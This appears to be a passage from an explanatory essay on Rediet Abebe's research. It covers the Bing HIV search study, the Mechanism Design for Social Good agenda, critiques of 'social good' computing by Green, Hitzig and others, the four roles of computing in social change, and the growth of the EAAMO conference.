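The ACM SIGecom committee praised the practical impact of Abebe's work but named no organisation or programme that had used it. MIT Technology Review wrote in 2019 that she was taking the findings to health ministries across Africa, without naming any. The biography for her March 2020 talk at Princeton says her work had influenced organisations including the Ethiopian Ministry of Education and the US National Institutes of Health, but it lists no African health ministry.

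The evidence of practical impact comes from Abebe's own accounts and from texts written to honour or introduce her. It supports the claim that she shared the results with officials, but it does not identify a health campaign that changed because of the study or measure any effect on health.

The paper also proposed changes to search engines, such as highlighting reliable links or showing advertisements for testing clinics and support groups. In an interview with Omaar, *5 Q's for Rediet Abebe, Co-founder of Mechanism Design for Social Good*, Abebe suggested that a search engine could also show the nearest testing centre to someone who searches for HIV symptoms.

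Other researchers have also found search data useful. In *What We Ask about Coronavirus in Africa* (2020), published by Boston University School of Public Health, Amutorine and Nsoesie examined about 3,000 Google search questions from 21 African countries and advised health officials to answer the common ones on their websites. People asked, for instance, whether tests were free and whether a herbal tonic promoted by Madagascar's government worked. The article supports the general approach, but it doesn't mention the Bing study and so isn't evidence of that study's influence.

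Abebe shared the results with officials in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa. She told VentureBeat that some of them were already well aware of claims that prophets, moringa seed oil or garlic could cure HIV, but were less aware of people's questions about discrimination and stigma.

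## What part can computing play in social change, on this view?

Abebe and Kira Goldner, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, started MD4SG in 2016 as a small online reading group. Abebe told Quanta Magazine that they were inspired partly by kidney exchange and school assignment, where mechanism design had already proved useful. In *Mechanism Design for Social Good*, Abebe and Goldner (2018) set out a research agenda for finding other such areas. Their suggestions included allocating affordable housing, designing health insurance markets and setting subsidies to reduce economic inequality.

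### The agenda and its name

Housing is an example of how incentives matter. Suppose a city has to assign one flat to each applicant. Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a method in 1979 that is efficient and fair by natural standards, but applicants can sometimes do better by misreporting what they want. Letting applicants choose in a random order, as in the earlier seminar example, avoids this but fails the same standard of fairness. Abebe and Goldner listed the design of a truthful, fair and efficient method as an open question. Waiting lists add a difficulty, because applicants must also decide whether to accept the flat on offer or wait for a better one.

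Abebe and Goldner suggested asking who would benefit most from a subsidy, which may not be the most deprived people. Their example was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash to spend as they choose. One family may start a business and another may pay the rent, so the same sum can have very different effects. They also mentioned health insurance but did not discuss it further.

They wanted to involve experts from each relevant field because computer scientists can easily choose the wrong objective or misjudge how people will behave. For instance, the sociologist Matthew Desmond estimated that there were 2.3 million evictions in the United States in 2016, and argued that eviction is a cause of poverty. A programmer who saw eviction only as a result of poverty would undervalue preventing it. Abebe told Quanta Magazine that she starts a project by talking to social workers, policymakers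 and nonprofits, and chooses the question based on what she learns.

The income-shock model is algorithm design, and the Bing study is data analysis. Neither is mechanism design in the strict sense, because families in the model can't misreport their finances to get more aid, and the people who searched Bing were not responding to rules set by the researchers. The name better fits the wider programme, including Abebe's later work with Ethiopia's education ministry on how the country assigns students to more than 40 public universities. Students there submit their preferences, so a badly designed rule could reward lying about them. Abebe wanted to give students one of their top choices without filling a university with people from a single region. In 2021 she said the project was still at an early stage.

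### The case against technical fixes

Suppose a university adjusts its admissions algorithm so that students from different demographic groups receive offers at equal rates. Some applicants benefit, but high schools in poor neighbourhoods are no better than before. When someone asks for money to improve those schools, officials can point to the equal rates and use the algorithm as a substitute for that harder reform.

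Green (2018) made this objection in *Data Science as Political Action*, which argued that computing for "social good" approaches politics like a greedy algorithm, always taking the step that brings the largest immediate improvement. Such an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is better than anything nearby but far worse than the best one. Green repeated the argument in *"Good" isn't good enough*, a contribution to a December 2019 workshop on AI for social good.

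Green's main example is bail. Many Americans stay in jail before trial because they can't pay for their release. One reform replaces the payment with an algorithm's prediction of whether the defendant will miss court or be rearrested. Another ends pretrial detention. Both are incremental, but the first may make the second harder to achieve, because it gives detention a scientific justification. Designers who compare an algorithm only with the current system can overlook the option of ending detention.

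Green also complained that the field rarely defines "good", but called MD4SG the "notable exception" because it had a clear agenda. That agenda doesn't answer the objection about greedy algorithms, since "access to opportunity" can mean making competition for existing opportunities fairer or creating more of them.

*The normative gap* (Hitzig, 2019) examines a further problem with mechanism design through the redesign of Boston's algorithm for assigning children to public schools. Hitzig argues that mechanism design can implement an ideal theory of justice, roughly an account of what would be fair if society were already broadly just. The mechanism's objectives may then differ from what policymakers wanted, and people may find it harder to criticize the policy on moral grounds. Hitzig calls this a "technology of depoliticization". Parents who object that the good schools are all in rich neighbourhoods,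 for example, may be told that the algorithm treated everyone equally.

Some of the field's own members are dissatisfied too. The economist Piotr Dworczak, in *Inequality and Market Design*, argues that mechanism design still lacks a comprehensive theory of how to design markets with inequality in mind. But better theory would probably not satisfy Hitzig, who worries about what happens when theory becomes policy.

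The most direct criticism of the MD4SG agenda came later, in *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects* (Reiber, 2026). Reiber argues that the agenda treats markets and the legacies of colonialism as fixed constraints, and relies on new technology for progress instead of structural change or collective action. This is largely right about the 2018 article, which discusses poverty in developing countries without mentioning colonialism. But Abebe and Goldner did warn that automated tools do nothing about the housing shortage and can deepen inequality.

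Reiber also objects that mechanism design assumes people compete rather than cooperate. This objection is less convincing, because a truthful mechanism also works when everyone is honest. It protects honest people from losing out to those who would lie.

### Four roles

In December 2019, the month she graduated, Abebe and five colleagues, including Barocas and Kleinberg, posted a reply to this kind of criticism, *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They cited Green's essay and used the college admissions example themselves. They rejected the idea that technology can solve injustice on its own, and asked whether computing could still support fundamental reform. They presented the paper at a conference that opened in Barcelona on 27 January 2020, the day of Abebe's Columbia talk. Nothing in the paper indicates that it was part of her thesis.

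Abebe and colleagues proposed four roles for computing. The first is **diagnostic**, in which researchers use computing to measure a problem without claiming to solve it. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that several commercial facial analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and advocacy led some governments to restrict facial recognition. Abebe and colleagues also cite the Bing study as a diagnosis of unmet health information needs.

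The risk is that a published measure can become a target. Under a US hiring guideline, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80 percent of another's is strong evidence of discrimination. If a firm hires 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, the ratio is 78 percent. The firm can reach 80 percent by hiring one more woman, without changing whatever put women at a disadvantage.

Diagnosing a social problem also doesn't solve it. Abebe and colleagues point out that the extent of homelessness and mass incarceration in the United States is well known, but there is too little will or consensus to deal with them. People can also disagree about what should follow from a diagnosis. In interviews for *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of a predictive policing tool, reform advocates favoured the tool, while people who wanted to abolish policing and prisons opposed it. Finding and correcting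 bias in the tool would not resolve that disagreement.

As a **formalizer**, computing forces people to state exactly what they want. An employer can promise to hire "the most qualified applicant" without saying what that means, but an algorithm needs a definition, which others can then challenge. Abebe and colleagues give the income-shock model as an example, because its min-sum and min-max objectives can rank families in opposite orders.

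Bail is a more troubling case. The legal question is whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone, but some tools count any missed court date, even one missed for lack of transport. A precise definition makes this mismatch easier to notice, but it can also do serious harm if nobody challenges it. Designers tend to use whatever data they have, and values that are hard to quantify may be left out. A model can also focus attention on individuals when the problem is an institution.

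The income-shock model can both widen and narrow a debate. Family A in the earlier example had an income of 10, expected losses of 4 and a ruin probability of 0.40. Raising its income by about 3.3 would reduce that probability to 0.30, and so would cutting its expected losses from 4 to 3, perhaps by abolishing a fine. The formula can therefore be used to argue for preventing shocks. In the allocation problem, however, the shocks and the budget are fixed, and the only question is who should receive the money.

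The third role is **rebuttal**, in which technical experts show what computing can't do. US immigration officials once planned an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of computing scholars wrote that no method could reliably measure this, and the government later dropped the plan.

A rebuttal can also take the form of a proof. Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, two of the paper's authors, had earlier helped prove a limit on risk scores. Suppose that in each of two populations, 60 percent of the people a tool labels high-risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those it labels low-risk. The tool labels 50 of 100 people high-risk in the first population and 25 of 100 in the second. It then wrongly labels as high-risk a third of the people who would not reoffend in the first population, but only a seventh in the second. When reoffending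 rates differ between populations, no algorithm can avoid some disparity of this kind unless it predicts perfectly.

Objecting to a tool because it doesn't work is risky, since someone may then improve it. Critics who object to facial recognition only because it misidentifies black people have no objection left once it identifies everyone accurately, even if the police then use it for oppressive surveillance. Conversely, software's inability to detect hate speech perfectly doesn't excuse online platforms from trying to filter it.

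The fourth role is **synecdoche**, named after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Computing plays this role when a technology draws attention to an older and larger problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes automated systems for deciding welfare eligibility in Indiana, ranking homeless people for housing in Los Angeles and predicting child neglect in Pennsylvania. Her main subject is poverty, but Abebe and colleagues think the book received more attention because it was about algorithms.

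That attention may stay on the technology. When a Finnish company paid for prisoners to label data for AI, the story appeared mainly in the technology press. Critics pointed out that exploitative prison labour was nothing new, and that AI was only what drew attention to the story. Blaming algorithms can also be a convenient way to express outrage without confronting the policies behind them.

### Does this answer the critics?

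The reply refutes the view that technical work can only make small improvements to existing institutions, because a proof that no risk score can avoid a certain disparity gives people a reason to question risk scores altogether. The visa example is weaker evidence of influence. The plan was cancelled after the letter, but that doesn't show that the letter caused the cancellation.

Many of the paper's best examples, however, are of computing used to criticize computing. Computer scientists have obvious authority to judge technologies such as facial recognition, risk scores and automated visa decisions. It is less clear how they can help with problems like poverty, which would exist without algorithms. In one somewhat encouraging case, Los Angeles's system for ranking homeless people contributed to a 2016 strategy report, after which funding for low-income housing and homelessness services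 increased. Such a system can thus help show that there are too few resources to allocate, though other causes may explain the increase.

The reply also doesn't show that better allocation leads to deeper reform. If a city uses the income-shock algorithm to divide the same budget among the same families, it is still making the kind of incremental improvement Green describes. That can be worth doing, because a family facing eviction can't wait for a new housing policy. But the improvement could also delay that policy, depending on the politics around it, and the four roles don't help much in predicting whether it will.

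Hitzig's objection applies most directly to formalization, which Abebe and colleagues hope will give the public something definite to debate. Precision probably helps residents if they can argue about the goal before the city adopts an algorithm, but it can make the decision harder to challenge if experts choose the goal and present the output as neutral. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that formalization does not guarantee an open process. In 2021 Abebe said that insights from the income-shock work had been useful in discussions with policy and nonprofit organisations, but she did not describe a public debate of this sort.

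There seems to be no published rebuttal of the paper itself. Green (2021) cites it with approval in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, to support the point that algorithms best promote social change alongside wider reforms of policy and governance. Green also defends incremental reforms, provided that people choose them with a more ambitious goal in mind. Green and Abebe therefore disagree little in principle. They differ more in emphasis, with Green stressing the need to compare every algorithm with non-technical alternatives.

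### From MD4SG to EAAMO

The reading group grew into a community spanning more than 50 countries, and in 2021 it launched an annual conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO), which Abebe co-founded. The community, which now uses the conference's name, reported in a newsletter that it had more than 3,000 members from 150 institutions. It said its mission was to put the perspectives and interests of marginalized groups at the foundation of systems that allocate resources. That mission goes further than the 2018 agenda, which emphasized collaboration with experts.

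EAAMO held its fifth conference at the University of Pittsburgh in November 2025 and its sixth in Munich on 5–7 November 2026. Its working groups, which bring researchers and practitioners together, were recruiting new members for autumn 2026. ACM EAAMO listed artificial intelligence and machine learning ahead of mechanism design in its description of the Munich conference, and invited social scientists to examine how these technologies fit into society. It accepted "problem pitches" as well as research papers, so a contribution could begin with a problem that had no technical solution yet.

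"Social good" computing still draws broader criticism. In the AI Now Institute's *AI for good*, an interview published before India's 2026 AI summit, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane argued that ending hunger or widening access to education requires political will and negotiation, which technology can't supply. Birhane mainly criticized large companies, and the interview called for governments to demand evidence of benefits and support small projects rooted in communities. Kudu, a project in the 2018 MD4SG agenda, comes fairly close to that kind of project. It is a text-message marketplace that works on basic phones and connects farmers in rural Uganda with buyers in cities. Abebe and Goldner reported that people across the country had used it for many trades, but they gave no figures on whether farmers earned more.
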